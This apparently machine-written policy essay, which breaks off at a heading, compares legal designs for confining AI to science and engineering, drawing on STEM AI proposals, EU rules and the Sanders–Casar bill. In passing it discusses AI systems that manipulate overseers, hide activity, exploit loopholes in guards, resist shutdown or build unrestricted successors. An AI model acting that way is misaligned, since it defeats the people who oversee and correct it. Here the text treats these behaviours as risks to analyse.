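# Mandate designs for restricting AI to technical domains

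## What a technical-only rule would allow and forbid

A technical-only mandate is a legal rule that allows artificial intelligence (AI) for science, engineering and mathematics and forbids or restricts AI that models or deals with people. A company could build a system that predicts the shapes of proteins or searches for mathematical proofs, but it could not freely offer a chatbot that gives marriage advice or software that ranks job applicants by their predicted behavior. No country appears to have such a mandate in force. The idea comes from AI safety research, where a few authors proposed it as a way for researchers to design systems, which leaves open whether a government could impose it on unwilling firms.

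The definition covers both dealing with people and modeling them, but a system can do a lot of one and little of the other. Whether a system deals with people depends on its use. It is human-facing if its users treat it as an assistant, adviser or companion, or if somebody uses it to influence or assess people. Modeling people is the ability to predict what they believe, want and will do. An automated phone menu deals with people all day but hardly models them. A large model that works only on physics problems in its developer's data center may deal with almost nobody and still be able to predict people well, because of the text it was trained on. The safety argument for a mandate is mostly about the ability to model people, but much of what an outsider can easily see is how a system is used.

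### How developers make and use a model

A current AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, plus a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. In training, the developer shows the model a piece of data, measures the error in its output, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. For a language model, the basic task is to predict the next fragment of text in a huge collection of human writing. People write about what they think and want, so a model that gets good at this task also learns a good deal of human modeling, without anyone having decided to add it.

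Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually much shorter than the original training. A developer might use it to turn a raw text predictor into a polite assistant, or to make an assistant better at chemistry. Because fine-tuning starts from the existing weights, the model keeps much of what it learned before. Running a finished model to answer someone's question is called inference, and it doesn't change the weights.

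A developer releases a model when it lets outsiders use it. It can keep the weights and offer access through a website or paid API, or it can publish the weights so that anyone with suitable hardware can run and fine-tune the model. Internal use is limited to the developer's own organization. A released model and an internal one can have identical weights and abilities.

### The case for AI that knows little about people

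*Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) is the fullest early argument for avoiding human modeling. Much safety research at the time aimed to build systems that learn what people want from their stated preferences, behavior or approval. Kumar and Garrabrant gave reasons to be wary of this approach and asked for more practical work on systems that don't model humans.

Their main reason is that an AI's work is harder to check if the AI has information about people. Suppose engineers ask a very capable AI to design the transit system for a new city. They first test it on an invented city in a sealed environment, and it produces a sensible-looking design with supporting arguments and figures. If the system has information about transit but little about people, the design's apparent quality is decent evidence that it is good. If the system also has information about what people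 find convincing, the design may look good partly for that reason. The engineers can't check this independently, because their own judgment is the test. Kumar and Garrabrant compared this to a student who studies past exams instead of the subject, so that a higher score reveals less about what the student knows.

Kumar and Garrabrant did not think that removing human models would remove the problem. Engineers who rework the system until its designs look better are also slowly selecting for designs that fool them. But this selection acts only between versions of the system, and Kumar and Garrabrant expected it to be weaker than selection within the system's own search for an answer.

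The other reason is that even developers with a sound theory of safe AI might implement it badly, and a faulty system that knows a lot about people can go wrong in worse ways than one that knows only about puzzles. A good psychological model makes it easier for the system to hide its activity, find a loophole that a guard has overlooked, or talk an operator into something. Kumar and Garrabrant wrote that "human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space," meaning that a small error in building the first could produce the second. They also raised more speculative worries, including that a detailed enough model of a person might itself be capable of suffering.

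A year later, *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) described a concrete design called STEM AI. The developer trains a model purely on abstract problems from science, engineering or mathematics, and uses transparency tools (methods for working out what a network is computing) to make sure the model isn't reasoning about anything outside those subjects. Such a model might become very powerful at technical work and still lack most of what it would need to deceive anyone.

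Hubinger acknowledged that a strong enough problem-solver might still develop aims that conflict with human ones, since resources and freedom from interference help with almost any goal. Leaving out human models would make this easier to prevent, but preventing it would still take work. Hubinger noted that a model that considers only things inside the sandbox could build a second model that considers things outside it. The restriction also makes AI much less useful, though Hubinger thought that protein folding or nanotechnology alone might bring larger economic gains than any other form of advanced AI.

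STEM AI cannot help with alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend, because that work requires thinking about people. Hubinger therefore saw a danger that STEM AI would speed up technology in general, including the development of more advanced AI, without making that AI any safer. A fully effective mandate would expose a whole country to this danger.

The main argument against avoiding human models is that doing so may weaken oversight. Developers keep a system in check partly by having people judge its work, and more careful judging covers how the system reached an answer as well as the answer itself. A system trained on those judgments learns what its overseers notice, approve of and miss. A developer can avoid this by grading only results, for example by having a computer check whether a proof is valid. But the developer then gives up its say over the method, and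 the system may reach correct answers by reasoning that nobody understands or would have wanted.

How someone weighs these risks depends largely on how much they trust oversight. If people can reliably catch a system that is trying to manipulate them, then teaching it something about its overseers is a minor drawback of close supervision. If they can't, it may be better to have a system in which any reasoning about people is a warning sign. Telling thoughts about physics from thoughts about people seems easier than telling honest thoughts about people from dishonest ones. But the first distinction gets harder to draw with systems far more capable than any human, which might work out a lot about people quickly and from very little information.

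Both sides can accept that human modeling comes in degrees. Kumar and Garrabrant pointed out that even an abstract puzzle contains traces of whoever composed it, and that the designer of a transit system can hardly ignore its passengers. A system for sales or marketing needs far more knowledge of people than a system for physics, however its developer trains it. This suggests a modest mandate that pushes AI toward physics and engineering and away from persuasion, without requiring any system to know nothing about people. This seems to be the version a legislature could most plausibly write, but it weakens the original safety case, which rested on AI systems being ignorant of people.

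Every version of the rule has a timing problem. Kumar and Garrabrant thought that developers should decide early whether to use human models at all, and they expected a system trained in a virtual world to learn much less about people than one trained on human text and video. The large developers have long been training their systems on human text and video.

### How technical and conversational AI merged

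When Hubinger wrote, it was unclear whether the machine-learning methods then making progress on theorem proving and protein folding would keep pace with language modeling on hard problems. By late 2026 the answer in mathematics was fairly clear, and it is awkward for a technical-only rule because several of the largest results came from general-purpose models (models that can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks).

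The plainest evidence of generality is an announcement by OpenAI (2026) that one of its internal models had disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. OpenAI said the proof came from a new general-purpose reasoning model that it had neither trained specifically for mathematics nor aimed at this problem. In October, Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard a basic logic problem is for computers. An internal research version of Claude found the core algorithm with no human input. Claude is also the name of Anthropic's chat assistant, and the company's researchers worked with Claude to improve the paper's presentation, which requires knowing what readers will follow. This is less direct evidence than OpenAI's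 statement, but it supports the same conclusion.

An earlier step in work on the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the prime numbers, better shows how people use such models. According to Anthropic, a staff member who is not a mathematician asked an unreleased version of Claude, in ordinary English, to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. The model tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Asked to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which wrote hundreds of small programs, and it found a new bound concerning the zeta function, the object at the center of the conjecture. It did this in Claude Code, a tool that Anthropic sells to programmers. In November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the hypothesis. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof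 runs to 17 million lines of code and that independent mathematicians confirmed its steps with several automatic checkers.

Developers found these results with general models, so a rule forbidding such models would have ruled out the ones they used. A narrower system might also have found the same results.

The products that scientists buy are just as mixed. OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier*, a November 2026 report on how more than 1,800 scientists used ChatGPT, found that 68% had used it to develop research ideas. OpenAI lists data analysis, code and molecular structures among what it offers scientists, along with manuscripts, presentations and grant applications, which are meant to persuade reviewers. A technical-only rule would therefore have to allow some uses of a single product and forbid others, often within the same afternoon's work, rather than separate one set of companies or products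 from another.

### Five levers

In Hubinger's design, the developer verifies the restriction by looking inside the model. A legislature needs a restriction that a regulator can check from outside, even if the firm does not want to help. There are five main candidates for the rule's lever, meaning the thing it acts on.

- A product ban forbids certain categories of system, such as AI companions, and leaves the rest alone.
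- A licensing rule lets firms offer human-facing systems only with a permit.
- A training-data rule limits what a model may learn from, for instance by keeping out conversations and social media, and it comes closest to STEM AI.
- A compute-linked condition attaches duties to the computing power that goes into a model, which regulators count in FLOP (one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation).
- A purchasing rule uses the government's own contracts, so that agencies buy only systems that meet the restriction.

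### Four test cases

The same four systems make a useful trial for each lever. All four are invented, though each has close relatives in the real world.

The protein model takes a protein's sequence of building blocks and predicts the shape it folds into. Its developer trained it on sequences and laboratory measurements, and it has no language ability. Scientists chose which proteins to measure, so the data slightly reflects human interests, but it is hard to see how anyone could use the model to manipulate people. Any sensible technical-only rule should allow this system. If a policy lever burdens it, for example because it used a lot of computing power, that counts against the lever.

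The coding assistant writes software and machine-checkable proofs, and it takes instructions and explains itself in English. Its purpose is technical, but to act on a loose request it has to guess what the user means, and Kumar and Garrabrant saw no good way to turn vague wishes into exact specifications without modeling humans. Supporters of a mandate could reasonably disagree about whether to allow the assistant. It learned from human writing and probably knows a lot about people, but forbidding it would give up much of the benefit that the mandate was supposed to preserve.

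The relabeled assistant is a general chatbot that its seller now calls "engineering support". Relabeling means changing a system's description, declared purpose or legal category without changing what it can do. This assistant has the same weights as before and will still discuss a user's divorce, so a rule aimed at human-facing AI ought to catch it. That is difficult because the seller can truthfully describe its technical uses. For example, a November 2026 item in OpenAI's *Research* listing describes how ChatGPT and the company's coding tool Codex help engineers with computer-aided design, circuit boards and simulation. Those uses are real, but ChatGPT is still a general assistant.

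The in-house model is a general model that its developer never releases, so it has no customers or sales page. Only the staff use it, for research, for code and perhaps for advice on what the company should do next. Real developers do use models this way, at least for a time. As Willison (2026) noted, OpenAI reported in August 2026 that it had solved ten long-stalled mathematical problems with an internal version of Astra, which it called its next major model. By November, GPT-6 Astra was on OpenAI's list of launched models, and the company's *Science* page was presenting a physics proof made with its help. On the safety argument, keeping such a model in-house does little to reduce the risk. It deals with few people, but they include those who train it and run its safeguards, whom a manipulative system would have most reason to mislead.

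## Drawing the line between technical and general-purpose systems

Whichever policy mechanism a legislature chooses, it has to define which systems the restriction covers. It could define them by the purpose they are sold for, the subjects they deal with, the kind of output they produce, or what they can do when tested. Working legal language already exists for the last two criteria, with the European Union (EU) using output and a bill in the US Congress using capability. Neither set of drafters was trying to write a technical-only mandate, so their wording only partly fits the four test cases.

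### Intended purpose

A purpose definition might restrict any system that its provider offers as a personal assistant, adviser or companion, or for influencing or assessing people.

The protein model is clearly outside this definition. The coding assistant is outside it too, but only because of the word "personal", since programmers certainly treat it as an assistant. Wording that leaves out technical assistants also leaves out the relabeled assistant, because "engineering support" is a technical purpose and the seller does have engineers among its customers. The definition doesn't cover the in-house model either, because nobody offers it to anyone.

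The definition does have practical advantages. A developer knows what it plans to sell before it starts training, so it can tell early whether the rule applies, and a regulator can start by reading the sales page. The definition also works well for products whose purpose is the selling point, such as AI companions, because a company can hardly sell companionship without advertising it.

A drafter could instead cover any system that many people actually use for personal advice, whatever the provider calls it. That would cover the relabeled assistant, but it might also cover the coding assistant if enough programmers asked it how to handle a difficult manager, which the provider couldn't know in advance. Somebody would also have to look at what users ask about, so in practice this becomes a rule about subject matter.

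### Subject matter

A statute might define a system as restricted unless it accepts requests and gives answers only on listed technical subjects. Hubinger's STEM AI proposal applies a stricter version of this limit to the model's own reasoning. A statute that covers only requests and answers is easier to apply, but it does not limit what the model knows.

Listing the permitted domains is hard. A mandate meant to limit AI's modeling of people would presumably leave out psychology and economics, even though they are sciences. But human behavior also matters in subjects that nobody would want to exclude. An epidemic forecast depends on whether people stay home when they are ill, and the design of a drug trial depends on how many patients will skip doses.

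Programming is harder to classify, because software can be about anything. Suppose a company asks the coding assistant for a program that picks, for each subscriber, the message most likely to stop them from canceling. This is an ordinary programming request, but the finished program is a persuasion tool. A definition based on the form of the request would allow it. If the definition depends on the program's purpose instead, the coding assistant has to refuse a lot of everyday commercial work and judge people's intentions to know when to refuse.

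The relabeled assistant fails the definition because it will still discuss a divorce. Its seller can fix that with a filter, a second program that reads each request and blocks anything not on the list. The filter does more than relabel the assistant, because users can no longer get divorce advice. But the weights are unchanged, so anyone who removes the filter has the general assistant back.

The definition is weakest for the in-house model. Its developer uses it largely for code and AI research, which almost any list of technical subjects would include. A system that can model people very well could therefore work solely on designing its successor and still stay within the permitted subjects.

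### Form of output

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) interpret the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Under the guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if its developer used more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to train it and it can generate language (as text or audio), images from text, or video from text. An outsider can apply this criterion without judging anyone's purpose.

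The compute figure is low by current standards. According to the European Commission, it is what developers typically use to train a model with one billion parameters (another word for weights) on a large dataset. A common rule of thumb allows a rough check. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each fragment of text, so the total is

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of fragments. With $N = 10^9$ and $C = 10^{23}$, $D$ comes to about 17 trillion fragments, which is a great deal of text for a small model. The threshold therefore removes hobby projects and little else, and the output condition does most of the work of separating a scientific model from a general one.

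The Commission chose these outputs because they allow flexible generation of content across a wide range of distinct tasks. Language is the clearest case. A person can describe almost any intellectual task in words and read the answer in words, including translation, legal advice and physics derivations. A model that produces only the coordinates of atoms in a protein can't be used for these tasks. Language output is thus a fairly good proxy for generality. Generality itself is difficult to observe, but anyone with access to a model can see whether it writes sentences.

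The Commission allows exceptions to this criterion in both directions. A model that meets it may still fall outside the category if it lacks significant generality, and a model below the compute threshold may fall inside the category if it can competently do a wide range of tasks. The first exception is needed for models such as a speech transcription model trained on a huge number of recordings, which outputs text and could pass 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP but only transcribes speech. Models that only sharpen images, forecast the weather or play a game are easier to classify, since most of them don't meet the criterion because they don't produce language, or pictures from a written request.

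The criterion correctly excludes the protein model, however much computing power its developer used. It covers the coding assistant because the assistant writes explanations in English, and programs and proofs are also text. The assistant's developer could try to use the exception for narrow models, but an assistant that can write software for a bank, a hospital and a video game is hard to present as narrow. Restricting its output to code wouldn't change much, because a program can contain English comments or print an essay.

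The criterion handles the relabeled assistant well, since a new name changes neither the training compute nor the output. Light retraining for "engineering support" would also not create a new model under the Commission's rule on modifications. A firm that fine-tunes somebody else's model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, and light retraining would use far less. But someone who fine-tuned a large mathematics model into a companion would probably also stay well under a third, and so would not take on a provider's duties, even though this is the change a technical-only mandate is meant to prevent.

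The in-house model meets the criterion just as an identical released model would. Duties follow only if the developer has placed it on the market, a phrase the Commission interprets to include some internal uses.

Under the AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. These duties are inconvenient, but the model stays legal. Under a technical-only mandate, the same classification could decide whether a firm may sell its main product. Firms would argue much harder for the narrow-model exception, and a regulator would need a far more exact definition of "significant generality" than the EU has needed so far. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority,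 and the Commission expects to assess cases one by one.

The AI Act offers a procedure for such arguments in its stricter category for models with systemic risk (roughly, risk of large-scale harm). The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP belongs in this category. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced models. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold. A mandate could likewise presume that any large model with language output is general-purpose unless the developer, who knows most about the model, proves otherwise. The mandate would still have to define what the developer must prove.

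### Measured capability

A capability definition classifies systems by what they can do, regardless of names and formats. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposed one with three parts: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and adaptability), and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). Aguirre is concerned with systems that combine all three at or above the level of the most capable humans, which the essay defines as artificial general intelligence (AGI). A system strong in only one or two can be extremely capable and still count as what Aguirre calls Tool AI.

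The most capable and dangerous systems would then need extensive guarantees of safety and controllability before development and again before deployment, while weaker or more specialized systems would get oversight in proportion to their risk. Developers of systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superior intelligence would face strict liability, meaning that they pay for harm even if nobody shows they were careless. Developers of more limited systems would get legal protection from strict liability. Aguirre would also set hard caps on the computing power used to train and run models.

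The protein model does very well on this test because it is competent at one task and has almost no autonomy. The coding assistant's result depends on how people run it. Aguirre wrote in March 2025 that current systems might be general but need constant human oversight. A programmer who approves each change still uses a coding assistant that way, but Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis went on for a day and a half after a short request. The same weights can fall in a lower tier or close to the top one, depending on the software around them and how often a person steps in.

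Aguirre's line and a technical-only line differ most clearly on the relabeled assistant. A chatbot that only answers questions has little autonomy, so it could avoid the strictest tier while knowing a great deal about how to influence the people it talks to. Aguirre would not see this as a defect, since he hopes Tool AI will improve education and democratic processes, both of which involve constant dealings with people. His test works best on the in-house model, because a developer has strong reasons to give its own research system more autonomy, and because the guarantees are due before development, before the question of release comes up.

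#### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On September 3, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that defines superintelligence by capability. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary of the bill, defines it as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition separately covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

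The version they introduced on September 23 seems narrower. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that it covers any system that outperforms humans in most domains or tasks, or that is able to plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. The bill would also pause work on any system trained with 10<sup>25</sup> or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. After that, companies building or selling such systems would need a charter from the department.

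The change from "match or exceed" to "beat" matters because of how capable AI systems already were. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), OpenAI released Astra on the day of the announcement, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If so, it was at least close to meeting the September 3 definition. Neither wording specifies which humans an inspector should use for comparison, and a system can beat an average person in most fields and still lose to a specialist in each. Aguirre had raised this difficulty about the phrase "human-level AI" and chose top human capability as the standard.

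The broadest part of the bill is a further ban on "superintelligence precursor characteristics", meaning traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. Del Schlangen reported in the magazine Reason in November 2026 that the bill lists six such traits and that any one of them triggers the ban. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with that trait, even internally. The first trait is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is getting around restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists the capacity to give "uplift" (meaningful help) in designing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions.

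This list gives odd results for a technical-only mandate. The protein model is superhuman at only one task, so it is far from superintelligence, but someone might argue that it helps design biological weapons. The coding assistant almost certainly displays a forbidden trait, because much AI research consists of programming. The bill covers the relabeled assistant, whatever its seller calls it, and the in-house model, so it is stronger on relabeling and internal use than a rule based on purpose or subject. But most of the forbidden traits are technical skills, which a technical-only mandate would allow. Only the capacity to deceive humans is plainly about modeling people, and read literally, it would cover any system that can write a plausible false sentence.

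#### The dispute over the bill

Schlangen mainly objected that the precursor list already outlaws systems in use. As evidence, Schlangen cited the sponsors' own statement in a press release that today's models can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers and can automate research to build smarter AI. Schlangen also cited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research and development. Whether doubling the pace counts as "greatly" accelerating research is debatable, but the bill also covers automating research, without that qualifier.

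This reading of the wording is hard to dispute, but Sanders and Casar may not consider the result a mistake, since they listed these abilities as reasons for acting. Under their September 3 summary, the new agency would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, which suggests that a developer could bring some systems back within the law. Removal may be feasible for a tendency to resist shutdown. It is much less promising for the ability to automate AI research, because losing that ability would probably make a coding assistant worse at coding.

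The sponsors' case starts from the companies' own warnings. According to Roll Call, Sanders told reporters that it would be irresponsible to let AI leaders build more advanced products if they acknowledge that they are losing control. Casar said that no other industry runs on voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) quoted supporting statements from a researcher on OpenAI's safety staff and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Cappelletti also reported that the bill faced long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress.

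Other critics objected to the goal or to the method. Responding to the September 3 announcement, Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology-policy think tank, argued that more capable AI could speed up medicine and research, raise productivity and lower costs (ITIF, 2026). ITIF added that a ban would give China a strategic advantage without removing the underlying risks. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but wanted a more measured approach.

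The China objection applies to any national restriction, including a technical-only one, and the sponsors' answer is to seek international agreements as well. Castro's point about medicine and research is more useful for choosing a definition. Casar answered such worries by saying that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he spoke of medical breakthroughs still to come. The bill would not pause the protein model if it is small enough and nobody counts it as weapons help, but it probably would pause the general models behind the recent results in mathematics. A technical-only mandate is supposed to keep the benefits to medicine and research, and a ceiling on overall capability gives up a large part of them.

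By November, Casar was calling for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. This capability rule would be narrower but even further from the technical-only idea, because AI research is technical work that a system could do very well while knowing little about people.

### Whether any definition can separate the two kinds of assistant

Critics of a technical-only mandate can argue that no definition will admit useful technical assistants and also exclude general ones. The table gives the most likely result for each test case under the definitions above.

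| Definition | Protein model | Coding assistant | Relabeled assistant | In-house model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Not covered |
| Subject matter | Allowed | Allowed for some requests | Allowed once filtered | Allowed for research |
| Output (EU criterion) | Allowed | Restricted | Restricted | Restricted, if the rule reaches internal use |
| Capability (Aguirre) | Allowed | Depends on autonomy | Lower tier | Probably top tier |
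| Capability (Sanders–Casar) | Probably allowed | Restricted | Restricted | Restricted |

No row both allows the coding assistant in full and restricts the relabeled one. This is partly because a firm could build both products on identical weights, and any definition that depends only on the weights must then treat them the same. To tell them apart, the definition has to refer to something outside the model, such as the sales page, the filter or the instructions that the provider adds to each request. A firm can change all of these without retraining anything.

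The claim is right about models but too strong about services. A law could allow coding services that block personal conversation and forbid open-ended chat services, which might greatly reduce the number of people who ask an AI for advice. But it would not reduce the model's knowledge of people, which is the main concern in the safety argument.

Getting around the logical point requires technical assistants whose weights really are different from a chatbot's. One possibility is a system that accepts only formal specifications, written in a language that a computer can check, and returns only programs or proofs that meet them. A drafter could rewrite the EU criterion so that formal languages don't count as language, which would allow this system while still restricting every chatbot. Some mathematicians and chip designers would find it useful, but most people can't write a formal specification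 and would want another AI to translate their English into one. The translator would have to model humans to guess what they meant, and the law would have to classify this second system too.

Regulators could also measure human modeling directly, for example by testing how well a system predicts people's choices or changes their minds, and allow technical assistants that score below some ceiling. This would at least test the right ability. But a low ceiling would probably exclude coding assistants that learned from ordinary human writing along with chatbots, while a high one would probably allow both. A ceiling in between is useful only if developers can build a model that is strong at engineering and weak at predicting people. Today's large developers have little commercial reason to try, because they sell both abilities in the same product.

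## Observation, relabeling and the incentive to comply

A developer that makes its money from a general assistant will look for the cheapest way to satisfy a technical-only mandate, which is rarely to build a narrower model. Which alternative it chooses depends on what inspectors can see and what it would lose if caught.

### What an inspector can check

A feature of a system is observable if a regulator can check it without relying on the regulated firm's word. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a guide for lawmakers, starts its advice on enforcement with whether anyone can observe compliance. A regulator can easily verify that a developer submitted a model for review before release, or that a shipment of chips crossed a border. Checking whether a company's internal safety practices match its public commitments is much harder and requires whistleblowers, audits or investigations,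 which cost more and miss more.

What an inspector can observe also depends on access. A subscriber can ask the relabeled assistant about a divorce and read the answer, but cannot see what text the developer trained it on or whether the staff use a less restricted version. An inspector with a legal right to enter the building could find out more, but would still rely on employees to explain which records exist and what they mean.

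### Four ways to respond

A firm that falls under a mandate has roughly four options.

- Real compliance means doing what the mandate is for. The firm gives up the human-facing product, or trains a system that really is poor at modeling people.
- Redesign to just inside the boundary means changing the system as little as the wording allows. A seller that puts a topic filter in front of an unchanged general model is doing this.
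- Relabeling changes only how the firm describes the system, as with the chatbot sold as "engineering support".
- Retreat to internal use means that the firm stops offering the system to customers and keeps using it in-house.

Some of these look the same from the outside. If a chatbot disappears from the market, its developer may have deleted the weights or moved them to its own research department, and a regulator that only watches products can't tell which.

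Redesign is usually legal and may do some good, but a weak minimum standard can leave things worse than no standard. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) presents a mathematical model of a general developer that builds a system and a specialist firm that adapts it. Without regulation, the specialist always adds some safety effort on top of the developer's. Under a minimum standard, the specialist may bring the product up to exactly the legal minimum however little the developer does first, so the developer saves money by doing as little as possible. The paper includes a proof that whenever regulation backfires in this model, the firms only just meet the standard. The proof doesn't show how often real firms behave this way, but it is a reason to worry about a mandate that a simple filter can satisfy.

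### Three questions for every lever

The rest of the comparison puts the same questions to each lever.

- What can an inspector see without the firm's help?
- What can the firm change cheaply?
- Does the rule cover systems that the firm never sells?

A lever has to do well on both of the first two questions, so outsiders must be able to see it and a firm must find it hard to change. Anyone can see a product's name, but a firm can change it in an afternoon. Changing the training data is expensive because the developer would have to retrain the model, but outsiders can't see that data. The question about unsold systems is there to cover the in-house model.

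### When compliance pays

Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, gave the standard economic account of why people obey the law. He assumed that a person commits an offense if its expected benefit is greater than what the person could get by using the same time and resources in other ways. Suppose the offense brings in $Y$, the punishment is equivalent to losing $f$ in money, and the probability of conviction is $p$. The expected utility of the offense is then

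$$EU = p\,U(Y-f) + (1-p)\,U(Y),$$

where $U$ measures how much the offender values a given sum. A firm that cares only about its average profit values money in proportion to the amount, so the expression reduces to $Y - pf$. Let $G$ be the extra profit from violating a rule compared with obeying it, and $F$ the fine. The firm complies when

$$pF > G, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad p > \frac{G}{F}.$$

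As a hypothetical example, take a firm with a turnover of €20 billion that would gain €350 million by selling a forbidden assistant. A fine of 7% of turnover comes to €1.4 billion. Dividing the gain by the fine gives 0.25, so the fine deters the firm if the chance of having to pay it is above 25%. At a 10% chance, the expected fine is only €140 million and the violation is still worth €210 million on average. A fine of $1 million deters the firm at no probability at all, because a firm that was certain to pay it would still keep more than 99% of the gain. (Existing AI laws contain fines at both of these levels.)

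The 25% threshold is harder to reach than it looks, because $p$ is the probability of conviction, which requires the regulator to both detect the violation and win the case. An inspector might notice in a day that the relabeled assistant gives marriage advice, but the regulator might still lose the case over whether "engineering support" is a forbidden product. If the regulator wins half of such cases, it has to detect more than half of the violations to deter this firm.

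The actual fine is also likely to be lower than the maximum. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that regulators find it hard to justify severe penalties for isolated failures, since no system of rules can prevent every failure. Many regulators also have policies under which a firm that followed official guidance only has to fix the problem for the future. If the regulator in the example typically imposed a quarter of the maximum, the fine would be €350 million, which would only cancel the gain even if punishment were certain.

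Doubling the probability and doubling the fine have the same effect in this formula, but in practice the probability seems to matter more. Becker noted that people with judicial experience commonly thought so, though he found that none of the prominent theories explained it. Curl and Rozenshtein draw the same lesson from later research on deterrence, and suggest that governments may get more from investing in monitoring than from raising statutory penalties. However, the $1 million fine is too small to deter violations even if every one is detected.

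### Reputation, prison and respect for the law

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example about Indian data protection in which a company risks a reputational loss $L$ as well as a fine $F$. The company complies when compliance costs less than $p(F+L)$, where $p$ is the joint probability of breach and punishment. If compliance costs 100 million rupees a year, the maximum fine is 2.5 billion and the reputational loss is 1 billion, the company complies when $p$ is above about 3%. The paper concludes that the regulator's capacity to detect violations matters more than the size of the fine.

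A technical-only mandate is a less favorable case. A company that secures personal data spends money but keeps its business, whereas a mandate may require it to give up its main product. In the earlier example, adding a reputational loss of €350 million to the large fine lowers the required probability from 25% to 20%. But the loss might be smaller than that, or there might be none. Customers dislike a company that leaks their data, but many would presumably be glad if a company kept offering a chatbot that the government wanted to take away.

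Prison works differently because the manager, not the company, would serve the sentence. A manager may get only a small share of the €350 million, so even a low probability of prison could outweigh a bonus. The Sanders–Casar bill includes criminal penalties of this kind. But a prosecutor would have to show who decided what, and in a relabeling case the decision may consist of a marketing team's new description and an engineer's failure to add a filter.

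Many firms also obey laws without calculating whether compliance is profitable. Becker allowed for this by including willingness to break the law among the factors that affect the number of offenses. But fines and a sense of obligation can interfere with each other. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) recounts a study by Gneezy and Rustichini of daycare centers that began fining parents who collected their children late. Late pickups increased because parents treated the fine as the price of being late. A large AI developer could treat a $1 million fine the same way, and might have been more reluctant to break a rule that carried no fine. Parents are not corporations, so the study is only suggestive. The more ordinary worry is that conscientious firms will obey an unenforced rule and lose business to firms that don't. Curl and Rozenshtein think such a rule may be worse than none, partly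 because it gives the public an illusion of oversight.

### The scientific exception in the whaling convention

A technical-only mandate would forbid a profitable activity except for certain purposes, and regulators would then have to decide whose claims of purpose to believe. International whaling law has had this problem for decades. Article VIII of the 1946 whaling convention lets a member government permit its nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research," exempt from the convention's other limits. It also requires permit holders to process the whales as far as practicable, so they can sell the meat. The Scientific Committee of the International Whaling Commission (IWC), the convention's governing body, comments on each proposed permit but cannot block it.

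In 1982 the IWC set catch limits for commercial whaling at zero. Japan objected, which exempted it, but withdrew the objection in 1986 and became bound after the 1986–87 season. The next season it began a research program called JARPA, under permits it issued itself. This history comes from *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the International Court of Justice's judgment in a case Australia brought over JARPA's successor, JARPA II. Australia argued that the science was a disguise, and quoted a Japanese official who said in 1983 that the aim was to ensure whaling could continue "in some form or another." Japan replied that Australia had taken such remarks out of context, and that it made sense to start collecting data at once because the IWC had justified its ban by the lack of good data on whale stocks.

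The catch figures below come from the IWC's *Total catches* and include whales that the crews killed but failed to land.

| Antarctic season | Basis for Japan's hunt | Minke whales killed per season |
|---|---|---|
| 1986–87 | Commercial | 1,941 |
| 1987–88 to 2004–05 | JARPA permits | 241 to 452 |
| 2005–06 to 2013–14 | JARPA II permits | 103 to 856 |
| 2014–15 | No hunt | 0 |
| 2015–16 to 2018–19 | Permits for a new program | 333 to 335 |

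The first research season cut the catch by about 86%, so the label came with a large change in behavior. The numbers then rose, and JARPA II had a yearly target of about 850 minke whales, roughly double JARPA's last target, plus 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks.

#### The Court's test

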